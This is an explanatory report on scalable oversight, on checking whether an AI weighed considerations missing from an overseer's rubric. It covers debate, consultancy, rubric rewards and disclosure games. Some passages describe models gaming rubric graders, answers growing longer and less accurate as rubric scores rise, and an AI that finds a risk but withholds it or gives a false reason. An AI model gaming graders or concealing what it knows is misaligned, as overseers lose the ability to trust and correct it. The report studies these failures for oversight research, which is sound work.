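# Checking that an AI weighed considerations its overseer cannot list in advance

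## Why a list of expected considerations is not enough

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work they could not do themselves and cannot fully check. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of a long report on public policy, on which a reader who does not understand the science or the implications cannot give good feedback. Part of the difficulty is that a reader can check every claim in a report and still not notice what it leaves out. A common remedy is to list beforehand what a good answer should cover and grade the answer against that list.

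In this report, the overseer is the person or system that decides whether an AI's answer is good enough to accept or reward. A consideration is a fact, argument, risk or value that should affect the answer. Coverage is the share of these considerations that a piece of reasoning takes into account.

### A hospital by a river

Suppose a health authority asks an AI where to build a new hospital, and the AI recommends a site beside a river. The overseer's list contains cost, travel time for patients, and capacity, and the answer deals with all three well. But it does not mention that the plans put the backup generators in the basement, below the river's flood level, where a flood that cut the mains supply would also disable them.

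Hospitals have made this mistake. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hospitals struggled during Sandy, report says*, Hurricane Sandy flooded the fuel pumps in the basement of New York's Bellevue Hospital in October 2012. Bellevue eventually had to evacuate. *The Long Road to Recovery* reports that more than 1,000 patients had to leave hospitals in the New York area. The layout is not unusual. *When disasters strike the emergency department* reports that 75% of 185 Dutch hospital locations had a conceivable flood risk in 2015, and that most of the vulnerable ones kept their emergency generators on the first floor or in the basement.

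### The argument for the limit

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, against which someone grades an answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard way of turning one into a training reward. A grader marks each criterion $i$ as met ($s_i = 1$) or not met ($s_i = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If every weight $w_i$ is positive, that is

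$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Let cost carry 4 points, travel time 3 and capacity 3. The argument then runs as follows.

1. The score depends only on which listed considerations the answer covers.
2. Flooding is not on the list.
3. Take two answers that treat cost, travel time and capacity identically, one of which also points out where the generators stand. Both score 10 out of 10.
4. Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Between two answers with equal scores it favours neither, so it gives the AI no reason to go looking for the flood risk.

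The grade does nothing to encourage the AI to mention the generators, though the AI may do so anyway because it learned a general habit of thoroughness elsewhere. The overseer also cannot treat a perfect score as evidence of good coverage.

The problem is worse when an unlisted consideration competes with a listed one. Raising the generators above flood level costs money, and cost is on the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the general case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, the agent's reward includes only $J < L$ of them, and a resource constraint means that more of one attribute comes at the expense of others. They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the agent could lower an unmentioned attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase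 a mentioned one, and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising.

The theorem applies only loosely to rubrics. It assumes a reward that keeps rising as a listed attribute improves, whereas a yes-or-no criterion such as "stays within budget" adds no further reward once the answer meets it. It also concerns what happens to the world, while a rubric grades what an answer covers. Still, the pressure it describes appears in practice. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that training could raise a model's rubric scores while judges working without the rubric preferred the version from before that training.

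Lengthening the list helps only with considerations that somebody has already thought of. Joint Commission officials told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the commission, which accredits American hospitals, considers about 1,800 performance standards (*Hospital Emergency Preparedness and Response During Superstorm Sandy*, 2014). Even so, 89% of the hospitals that the Office surveyed in the disaster area reported substantial challenges during the storm. Missing standards don't explain all of these challenges, since some related to deficiencies that surveyors had already cited. After Sandy, it is easy to add the position of a fuel pump to the list, but the argument above applies to adding item 1,801 just as it did to adding item four.

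Another repair is to add a catch-all criterion, such as "raises any other serious risk". The first step of the argument then fails, because an answer that mentions the generators can earn points for it. But the grader must now also decide whether a risk that nobody expected is serious.

### Recognising what one could not have listed

People can often do that. The best evidence comes from *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), which asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in a personal decision. The students then saw a master list of possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked which of those matched one they had already listed.

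In the first study, 62 students considered the choice of a business school. They ticked 13.6 objectives on average, 7.6 of which they had not thought of themselves. Seventy-one percent had missed at least one of their own top five. In the third study, 28 students who were choosing a summer internship at the time had a week to think, reminders to keep thinking, and encouragement to consult other people. They still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later called relevant. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 and the ones they had produced 7.4. To check whether students would approve of any objective they were shown, the experimenters included a bogus one, which received an average rating of 2.9.

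Prompting people makes their lists somewhat more complete. In Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when the experimenters gave them category names, or when the experimenters challenged them to do better and warned them that important objectives were missing.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, build the same asymmetry into a method of supervision. They compare it to the difference in complexity theory between P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems whose answers it can check quickly. In their informal example, two AIs debate where someone should go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first AI then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The human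 judge had forgotten about the passport but easily sees that it matters. The second AI replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge favours Bali again.

An overseer who can recognise good points does not need to list them in advance, but still depends on some party raising them and on being able to assess them once raised. Bond and colleagues provide support for the claim about recognition but little evidence about assessment, because their students were judging what they themselves cared about and could hardly be wrong about that.

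For the hospital, part of the assessment is easy. *Averting flood-related deaths and injuries from hurricanes* recommends placing backup generators above potential flood levels, and a judge without engineering training can see why. It is harder to predict whether the river will reach the basement. KFF Health News examined the site in Tennessee where Ballad Health plans to rebuild Unicoi County Hospital, which a flood destroyed in 2024. The federal flood map, last updated in 2008, does not mark the new site as a hazard zone. But models from two climate data companies, Fathom and First Street, both estimate that a 100-year flood could cover much of it with more than two feet of water. A judge would see at once that flooding mattered, but would still have to decide whether to rely on the federal map or the companies' models.

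### Found, disclosed, weighed

"Did the AI consider flooding?" runs together three questions. Did the AI find the consideration at all? Did it disclose it to the judge? And did the consideration have any weight, meaning that it changed the conclusion? The answers can come apart in most combinations:

| What happened | Found | Disclosed | Weighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI never thought about where the generators stand | no | no | no |
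| It read the flood survey and left it out of both the decision and the answer | yes | no | no |
| It rejected another riverside site because of flooding, but gave travel time as the reason | yes | no | yes |
| It mentioned flooding in a closing paragraph, and would have recommended the same plan whatever the survey said | yes | yes | no |
| It moved the generators to an upper floor because of the survey, and said so | yes | yes | yes |

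An overseer could receive identical answers in the first two cases, but the remedies differ. If the AI didn't find a consideration, more searching is needed, perhaps by someone else, whereas if it found the consideration and didn't disclose it, the overseer needs a party with a reason to speak up. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence. In the fourth case the text looks fine, so the overseer would have to change the survey and see whether the recommendation changed too.

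A decision-maker can know every relevant consideration and still weigh them wrongly. The old Unicoi hospital stood in an area the government had labelled a flood zone for decades. Alan Levine, who ran the company that built it, told KFF Health News that the company knew of the risk and believed levees could protect the building. In September 2024 the river surrounded it with as much as 12 feet of water. Adding items to a list of considerations would not have helped, since flooding was already on it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) makes a related formal argument that an agent can care about all the attributes humans care about and, under certain conditions, still rank outcomes catastrophically wrong.

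### Not knowing and not thinking of it

An overseer who has never thought of the generators is unaware that they could flood, which is different from being uncertain whether they will. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and separates it from the more familiar conditions of risk and ambiguity. Under risk, the overseer has the possibility in mind and can put a number on it, say a 1% chance each year that water reaches the basement. Under ambiguity, she has it in mind but cannot settle on a number, perhaps because the flood maps disagree. Under unawareness, she does not have the possibility in mind, so she cannot estimate its probability at all.

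Being unaware of an event is different from giving it a probability of zero. Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, shows that the two lead to different choices. A manager who is certain that the generators will stay dry does not care what a contract pays if they flood, but she cares very much what it pays if they stay dry. A manager who has never thought about the generators does not care about either payment.

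An overseer who is uncertain about flooding can commission a survey, but one who has never thought of it won't know that a survey is needed. She may accept that she has probably missed something, but she cannot know that it is the generators. Nor does feeling confident show that she has missed nothing. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) uses the example of an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable but is unaware of the kind of fraud it is using to hide its losses.

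### Who might raise the missing point

Several protocols, or fixed procedures for reaching a verdict, try to provide a party that points out missing considerations. In each, the judge is whoever gives the verdict, usually someone less capable or less informed than the AI being judged.

In debate, as Irving and colleagues define it, two AIs each answer the same question and take turns making short statements, then a judge picks a winner. Each AI is rewarded only for winning. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An AI defending a hilltop site has an obvious reason to mention the generators by the river. But if both sites would flood, the debaters may both gain little by mentioning the flooding. Michael adds that debaters who don't understand the values of the person they serve will not know which arguments are relevant.

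In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer while a judge asks it questions. In the standard version the experimenters assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, explain that this simulates a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They also concede that it probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. In open consultancy the AI chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to ordinary use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In both versions no other AI argues against the consultant, and a judge who has never thought of the generators will not ask about them.

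A critic is a model or person whose task is to find faults or gaps in someone else's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a version in which the judge sees the problem, the proposed answer, and the critic's stance or argument.

### Three ways to be the weaker judge

A judge can be "weaker" in several ways, and experimenters have not all studied the same one. Some judges lack information. In one group of tasks that Kenton and colleagues used, the AIs could read an article that the judge could not, though a tool checked whether the AIs' quotations were genuine. In the hospital case, this would be an overseer who lacks the engineering drawings but could settle the matter if someone showed her the right one.

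Other judges have the relevant material but lack the skill to assess it. Kenton and colleagues also set questions in mathematics, logic and science where the judge had the same material as the AI but was a less capable model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) likewise gave their debaters no privileged access to the answers. A strong model argued, and the judges were either people without expertise in the topic or models that rank lower on benchmarks. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The AI judges had mixed results, and some became less accurate. Evidence about one kind of weak judge may therefore not apply to another.

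The last handicap is lack of time. An overseer might understand the drawings and the flood survey well enough to find the problem after a month's work, but have two hundred proposals to review by Friday. She needs someone to point her to the page with the basement plan, and sending her more documents would make matters worse. AI systems that take many actions put their overseers in this position even when a human could understand any single action.

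## Grading answers against a written rubric

A rubric suits an overseer with little time, because someone works out what matters once, before any answers arrive. But whoever grades with the rubric must remember that it may be incomplete, and people are bad at this.

### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) used one for a car that will not start, with seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Other groups did the same with a tree from which the experimenters had removed three branches.

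Every cause on a removed branch now belongs under "all other problems", so anyone who notices that branches are missing should assign many more cases to that category. Laypeople who saw the full tree put 39 of the 100 cases under the starting system, ignition and vandalism, and about 8 under "all other problems". A group that saw the tree without those three branches should therefore have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. When the battery, fuel and engine branches were missing instead, the number should have been 61 but was 23. Experienced mechanics did better, but their estimate was still only about half of what it should have been.

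*Fault Trees* mainly found that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". It also found that a branch seemed more important when it was presented as two separate branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations for the pruning effect and attributed much of it to availability. People judge how likely a cause is partly by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause missing from the page doesn't come to mind easily. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people with more domain knowledge were less biased, though they too failed to adjust fully.

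These experiments measured probability estimates rather than grades. Still, "all other problems" resembles the catch-all criterion that the health authority might add to its list, and it did little to remind people of what was missing. An overseer who looks at cost, travel time and capacity will probably overestimate how much of the decision those three cover.

### Two rubrics written by experts

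OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical advice, in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 realistic conversations. The model has to answer the user's last message in each conversation, and doctors wrote a separate checklist for each one. TechRound counts 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points, or a penalty if it describes something that would mislead the user. Another model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the answer meets. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

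The score is again the share of available points the answer earns, minus any penalties. Each criterion also belongs to one of five categories, including completeness. HealthBench therefore measures something like coverage, but only relative to the physicians' list.

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a similar test for moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for its 1,000 scenarios, with at least 20 for each. In one scenario, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. A second expert reviewed each rubric and could add what the first had missed. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The largest group, 39% of the criteria, covers whether the model identifies the relevant moral considerations and assumptions. The benchmark can be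 used to grade a model's intermediate reasoning as well as its final answer, so a model may still earn credit for a consideration it found but left out of the answer. For many commercial models, though, graders see only a summary of that reasoning.

MoReBench gives an answer credit for avoiding a fault, while HealthBench does not. Suppose a rubric has two criteria for things an answer should contain, worth +3 and +2, and one for something it should avoid, worth −3. An answer that includes the first, omits the second, and avoids the fault would earn 3 of the 5 available points (60%) on HealthBench and 6 of 8 (75%) on MoReBench.

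Both add up points, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that an answer can then fail on something critical and make up the points on easier criteria. Suppose the health authority learns about flooding and adds it to the list with 3 points. An answer that leaves out flooding can still score 10 out of 13, while one that covers flooding, travel time and capacity but leaves out cost scores only 9. One fix is to group criteria and give the points only when an answer meets the whole group.

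Adding up points also favours long answers, which have more chances to meet the rubric's criteria. *MoReBench* therefore reports a second score that falls as the average answer length rises above 1,000 characters.

To check that the rubrics did not favour one side of a dilemma, the researchers had experts write arguments of about 500 words for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The high-quality arguments averaged 0.53 for one conclusion and 0.55 for the other, which suggests the rubrics did not favour either side. But careful reasoning by one expert scored well below the maximum of 1 on another expert's rubric, perhaps because 500 words were too few to cover everything on it.

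### Have the models overtaken the list-writers?

OpenAI tested this fairly directly on HealthBench by having some physicians write answers unaided and others work from answers its models had already written. Towards AI's *AI Passes Physician-Level Responses in OpenAI's HealthBench* reports that physicians on their own scored about 0.13. Models from September 2024 scored about 0.28, and physicians who started from those models' answers reached about 0.31. The April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1, scored between 0.48 and 0.49, and physicians who worked from their answers scored in the same range, so the physicians no longer improved the answers on average.

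This is some evidence against relying on a physician to read a good answer and fill in what is missing. But the physicians' versions were also graded against the checklists, so adding a real danger that was not on the list did not raise a physician's score. The test therefore could not detect the kind of improvement that matters most here. OpenAI also noted that physicians do not normally write chat-style answers, which may explain part of their very low unaided score.

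*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports 2026 results on HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 and Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. OpenAI built the benchmark and ran its own models on it.

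In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians compared answers by GPT-5.5 Instant with answers written by other physicians. The panel rated the model's answers higher, including on completeness, and found that they less often missed warning signs or a needed referral. This is better evidence about coverage than a rubric score, since the panel could in principle notice a danger that nobody had listed. But the panel compared whole answers, and a physician whose answer is less complete overall may still think of something the model left out.

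On moral dilemmas, models can list many of the relevant considerations themselves. Strong models had scored only about 60–75% on MoReBench, which grades answers against rubrics written by experts, and the MoReBench paper concluded that moral reasoning was lacking in frontier models. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to write the rubrics instead. The models' rubrics captured 84–89% of the human rubric, while their ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored 68–72%. So the models could produce many of the considerations missing from their answers when the task called for a list.

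Zhu and Lazar then compared the human rubrics with those of 11 models to find criteria that only one side had. They used 100 dilemmas, chosen because the humans seemed to have the most unique material there. For each model and dilemma, about 5.2 criteria appeared only in the model's rubric and 2.3 only in the human one. Most of the models' extra criteria concern how to reason and advise, such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way or offering practical steps. The two sides were about even on consequences, harms and benefits, the category that would include a flooded generator, with 878 criteria found only in model rubrics and 917 only in human ones. The counts depend partly on GPT-5.4, which did some of the matching and also came out as the best rubric writer. Even so, the result is a good reason to combine both lists.

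Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the human criteria were narrower than MoReBench's own instructions allow. After two models rewrote these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, rose from 69.7 to 89.0, about the same score as much stronger models. They take the rise as a sign that the original wording understated the models' ability. The rewritten criteria may instead be so general that almost any fluent answer passes.

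### Criteria that appear during grading

The experts completed these rubrics before any model's answer counted for a grade. An earlier study found a problem with that order. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built EvalGen, a tool in which a model suggests criteria while the user edits them and marks sample outputs as good or bad. Nine practitioners who used language models at work tried it. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading. Even those who began by grading kept refining their criteria afterwards, and participants went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that nobody can completely settle the criteria before judging outputs. A study of nine people working on one task cannot establish how common this drift is, but the result fits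 Bond and colleagues' finding that people recognise objectives they had failed to list.

If examining answers reveals new criteria, a training process can keep examining answers to find more. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a human-written rubric and adds criteria as the model trains. Each training step works roughly as follows.

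1. For a given question, sample eight answers from the model in training and eight from a comparison model, which is either the original model or the version from the previous step.
2. Put the answers into eight pairs. Show each pair, together with the existing rubric, to another model called the extractor. The extractor looks for differences between the two answers that the rubric does not cover, and turns the meaningful ones into new criteria with weights.
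3. Merge the duplicates. About eight new criteria usually remain.
4. Have a grader model mark the answers against the old and new criteria together.
5. Adjust the model in training so that answers which scored above the average of their group become more likely.

One example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards any answer saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Another adds that calcium carbonate dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Both answers get full marks under the original rubric. The extractor can compare them and reward the first addition or penalise the second.

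Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, in this way. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, it won 55.0% of its comparisons, against 46.4% after training on the human rubrics alone. Correcting for answer length narrows the gap, with win rates of 30.4% and 28.0%. Accuracy on difficult science questions was 38.1%, against 36.2%. Adding one fixed set of general requirements to every rubric, as a kind of catch-all, lowered the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate to 44.4%.

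They support the method with a small theorem. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which training would push the model if every criterion that matters counted, and $g_R$ the direction in which the current rubric pushes it. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\right]}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

The square root measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to changes in its parameters $\theta$. The last term, $\|w_I\|_1$, is the total weight of the criteria that matter but are missing from the rubric. Adding one of these criteria to the rubric makes this term smaller, which lowers the maximum error in the parameter updates the rubric produces.

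But an overseer cannot calculate the bound, because it depends on the weights of criteria she has not thought of. The theorem also assumes that every criterion on the list belongs there. An extractor that adds a mistaken criterion could make the training signal worse, and the bound would not reflect the harm.

### More complete and less correct

Reward hacking means raising a grader's score without doing the task better. Irving and colleagues proposed debate partly to stop models from doing this to a judge, but models can also do it to a written rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions with rubric rewards, and distinguished two ways the score can mislead.

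One problem is that the grader can misapply the rubric. In one study, three stronger models checked the criteria for which the model in training had just begun to receive credit at each checkpoint. When the training grader was GPT-4o-mini, all three rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. Graders also accepted text on roughly the right topic in place of the specific claim. Such a grader might give the points for flooding to an answer that says only that the site's environmental risks deserve attention.

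The other problem remains when the grader applies the rubric well. After training with the better grader on medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the judges worked without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. They scored each quality on a seven-point scale:

| Quality | Change after training |
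|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the make-up of the rubrics is the cause. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed rewards an answer for containing something, and less than 9% concerns mistakes or things to avoid. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76% to 22.5%. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead, so a model can raise its score by adding material without checking it. Their evidence is correlational, and the judges that worked without a rubric were also models.

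Training made the answers more complete, which is much of what a rubric is for, but the answers also became longer and contained more false claims. The overseer with two hundred proposals to review by Friday might be worse off with a long answer that mentions the generators on page nine, among a dozen other risks, some of them imaginary.

Several methods are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model never optimises against quite the same criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Hiding criteria may stop a model from tailoring its answers to the rubric, but it cannot reward a consideration that the full rubric omits.

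### When the model is right and the key is wrong

An AI's answer sometimes exposes a mistake in the material used to grade it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, got 49 of them right at an average cost of under three dollars per calculation.

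The researchers at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong because the physicists who had supplied the problems had made subtle errors in their own solutions. The researchers found these errors when they looked closer and consulted the physicists. After the physicists corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every such case. Other physics benchmarks contain similar defects. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-grade apparent failures and separate the model's errors from the grader's errors and from defects in the benchmark, such as wrong reference solutions and missing assumptions.

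So the people who write the key can learn from the model they are grading. This worked in TheoPhysEval because the model's definite answer contradicted the key, which made somebody look again, and the physicists could then recheck the calculation to see who was right. If Astra had made the same mistake as the physicists, nobody would have had a reason to check.

An unlisted consideration doesn't produce this kind of conflict, because an answer that mentions the generators doesn't contradict a rubric that omits them. To get the same benefit from a rubric, the overseer would have to look for parts of the answer that match no criterion and ask whether the rubric should cover them. Rezaei and colleagues' extractor does something close to this.

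### Where the new criteria come from

The argument about the hospital assumed a fixed list. If new items can be added, an answer that mentions the generators may eventually earn credit for it. Whether this overcomes the limit depends on who or what proposes the new items.

Rezaei and colleagues tell their extractor not to use its own knowledge. Every new criterion has to come from something in one of the two answers. This keeps the criteria concrete, but it means that the generators can enter the rubric only if some sampled answer mentions them. Suppose that one answer in a hundred does. The chance that at least one of the 16 sampled answers will mention them is then

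$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%$$

If only one answer in a thousand mentions the generators, the chance of a mention at any given training step falls to 1.6%. If the model never mentions them, the chance is zero at every step, however long training lasts. When an answer does mention them, the extractor still has to identify them as important. The method can teach the model to routinely raise a consideration that it now raises occasionally, which is very useful, but it cannot supply one that the model never raises.

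*MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training, using the model's errors on both the original cases and altered versions of them, while preserving the initial rubric's intended requirements. The altered cases may reveal problems that the original ones would not. But an omission can lead to a revision only after something identifies it as an error, which is again difficult when the overseer cannot list the relevant considerations in advance.

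A model could instead propose criteria from its own knowledge. Zhu and Lazar's results are encouraging, and researchers have started to build tools around the idea. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes Docent, which turns a vague description of a behaviour into a detailed rubric that human experts can check. This approach adds criteria the overseer could not have listed, but it relies on the model's ability to notice omissions. If the same model, or a closely related one, writes both the rubric and the answer, both will probably omit some of the same things.

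Experts who only check such a rubric may also miss the gap, as the fault-tree subjects did. It seems safer for them to write their own list before seeing the model's, and then merge the two. In Zhu and Lazar's comparison, the humans contributed more of the unique criteria about careers and reputations, and about effects on institutions and the public.

These methods work best when the AI has no reason to hide anything. An AI that read the flood survey but left it out of every answer would give the extractor nothing to compare, and it could also leave flooding out of any rubric it proposed. The overseer would then need someone else who knew about the survey and stood to gain by mentioning it.

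## Disclosure games and the meaning of silence

Economists use disclosure games to study what an informed party will reveal when it has a stake in the decision. In the basic version, that party can withhold facts but cannot fake them. For instance, a seller may keep quiet about a product's weaknesses but cannot legally lie about them. A buyer who is suspicious enough, and who knows what to be suspicious about, can still learn everything the seller knows.

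Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. If a seller truthfully states that a box contains at least six, the buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have stated "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller gives no number, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

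### How disclosure spreads

Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and a buyer pays a price equal to the quality she expects. The seller has a certificate that proves the quality and can show it for free.

1. If buyers read nothing into silence, a silent seller receives the average, 2.5. A seller of quality 4 does better by showing the certificate.
2. Buyers who expect this take silence to mean 1, 2 or 3, and pay 2. A seller of quality 3 now does better by showing the certificate too.
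3. Silence then means 1 or 2, which is worth 1.5, so a seller of quality 2 also discloses.
4. Only a seller of quality 1 has nothing to gain by disclosing. Silence therefore means 1.

Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one. The core of the proof is short. Let $p(q)$ be the price that a seller of quality $q$ ends up receiving. Any seller can prove its quality and receive $q$, so nobody accepts less. And buyers whose expectations are correct pay the right price on average:

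$$p(q) \ge q \ \text{ for every } q, \qquad \mathbb{E}[p(q)] = \mathbb{E}[q]$$

If any seller received more than its quality, another would have to receive less, which the first condition rules out. So $p(q) = q$ for every seller, and no seller gains from concealment.

If this result carried over to AI, an overseer could get full disclosure by assuming the worst about every omission. But the buyer in the model already knows that certificates exist, that the seller has one, and that showing it costs nothing. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An overseer who could verify that statement would already have solved much of her problem.

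### A buyer who has never heard of the certificate

In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) consider a buyer who is unaware of the rating system. The seller knows its own quality and rating but is unsure how the buyer will interpret a rating she has never seen before. They assume that the buyer's beliefs don't change when the seller stays silent.

In the example above, a silent seller then receives 2.5 no matter how many better sellers disclose. Sellers of quality 1 and 2 stay silent and get more than their goods are worth. Sellers of quality 3 and 4 disclose if buyers will understand the certificate. The second step of the unravelling never happens, because the buyer cannot wonder why a silent seller has not shown a certificate.

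Even a seller with good news may stay silent if the buyer might misread it. Halpern and Piermont give an example with three qualities, 1, 2 and 3, which the buyer thinks have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Without a rating, she expects 7/4. If a seller of quality 2 discloses and she understands the scale, she will pay 2. But she might think that the scale has only two grades, with qualities 1 and 2 sharing the lower one. In that case she will pay only

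$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac14} = \frac43$$

This is less than the 7/4 she would have paid if the seller had said nothing. Suppose the seller has to name a price in advance, and only buyers who understand the scale will pay 2. Then disclosure earns the seller more than silence only if the chance that a buyer understands the scale exceeds 7/8.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, also show that unravelling can fail when the receiver is unaware of something the sender could disclose. Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested this prediction in an experiment where a good had two features that mattered. Buyers in one condition knew both features existed but not their values, while buyers in the other were unaware of the second feature. As predicted, information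 unravelled in the first condition but not in the second.

However, the reason differed somewhat from the predicted one. Some sellers naively mentioned the second feature when, in theory, they should have stayed silent, and the buyers became confused. People may volunteer more than a purely self-interested party would, but an AI rewarded in training for winning a judge's approval may have lost that naivety. A judge who hears about a consideration for the first time may also not know how to interpret it.

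### When it pays to raise awareness

An interested party sometimes wants to tell the decision-maker about a possibility she has never considered. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who hires a contractor without knowing the contractor's costs. She offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a payment, and the contractor picks one or rejects them all. The contractor is aware of every possible cost level, but the buyer is unaware of some of them.

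Before she writes the menu, the contractor can tell her that other cost levels exist. The contractor doesn't prove which level is its own, and the range it reveals must include the levels she already knows and have no gaps. Francetich and Schipper make several assumptions about how she responds:

- She keeps the relative odds of the levels she already knew, unless the contractor's incentives allow her to rule one out. If she thought two levels equally likely and learns of a third, she might now give each a probability of 1/3. Economists call this rule reverse Bayesianism.
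- Her probabilities are log-concave, which implies that they rise to a single peak and then fall.
- She gives some probability to a newly revealed highest or lowest level.
- When she learns of higher costs, the range of levels she takes seriously never shifts downwards.

If she is unaware only of high costs, every contractor with such costs wants to tell her, because otherwise no contract on the menu would cover them. When there are three cost levels and she is unaware of the highest, the two cheaper kinds of contractor also want to tell her, because she has to pay a cheap contractor enough to stop it from posing as an expensive one, and this extra payment grows once she knows that higher costs are possible. With more than three levels, some of the cheaper contractors may lose by telling her, because she may concentrate on high-cost contractors and stop offering a contract that suits the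 cheaper ones.

If the only costs she is unaware of are low ones, no contractor tells her about them. Telling her would make all the contractors look expensive, and a contractor with unusually low costs earns more under the menu she offers while unaware.

If the hospital's builder must put the generators on an upper floor, the costs may be higher than the health authority thought possible, so the builder has a good reason to mention the flood. But the authority will pay too much if the builder knows a much cheaper way to protect the basement, because the builder has no reason to mention it.

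### Rivals

A rival can disclose what the first party leaves out. In the example with four qualities and a buyer who has never heard of certificates, suppose a competitor also has a copy of the certificate and gains whenever the buyer's estimate falls. The seller shows the certificate if the quality is 3 or 4, and the competitor shows it if the quality is 1 or 2. The buyer learns the quality in every case, even though she didn't know at the start that certificates existed and drew no inference from anyone's silence.

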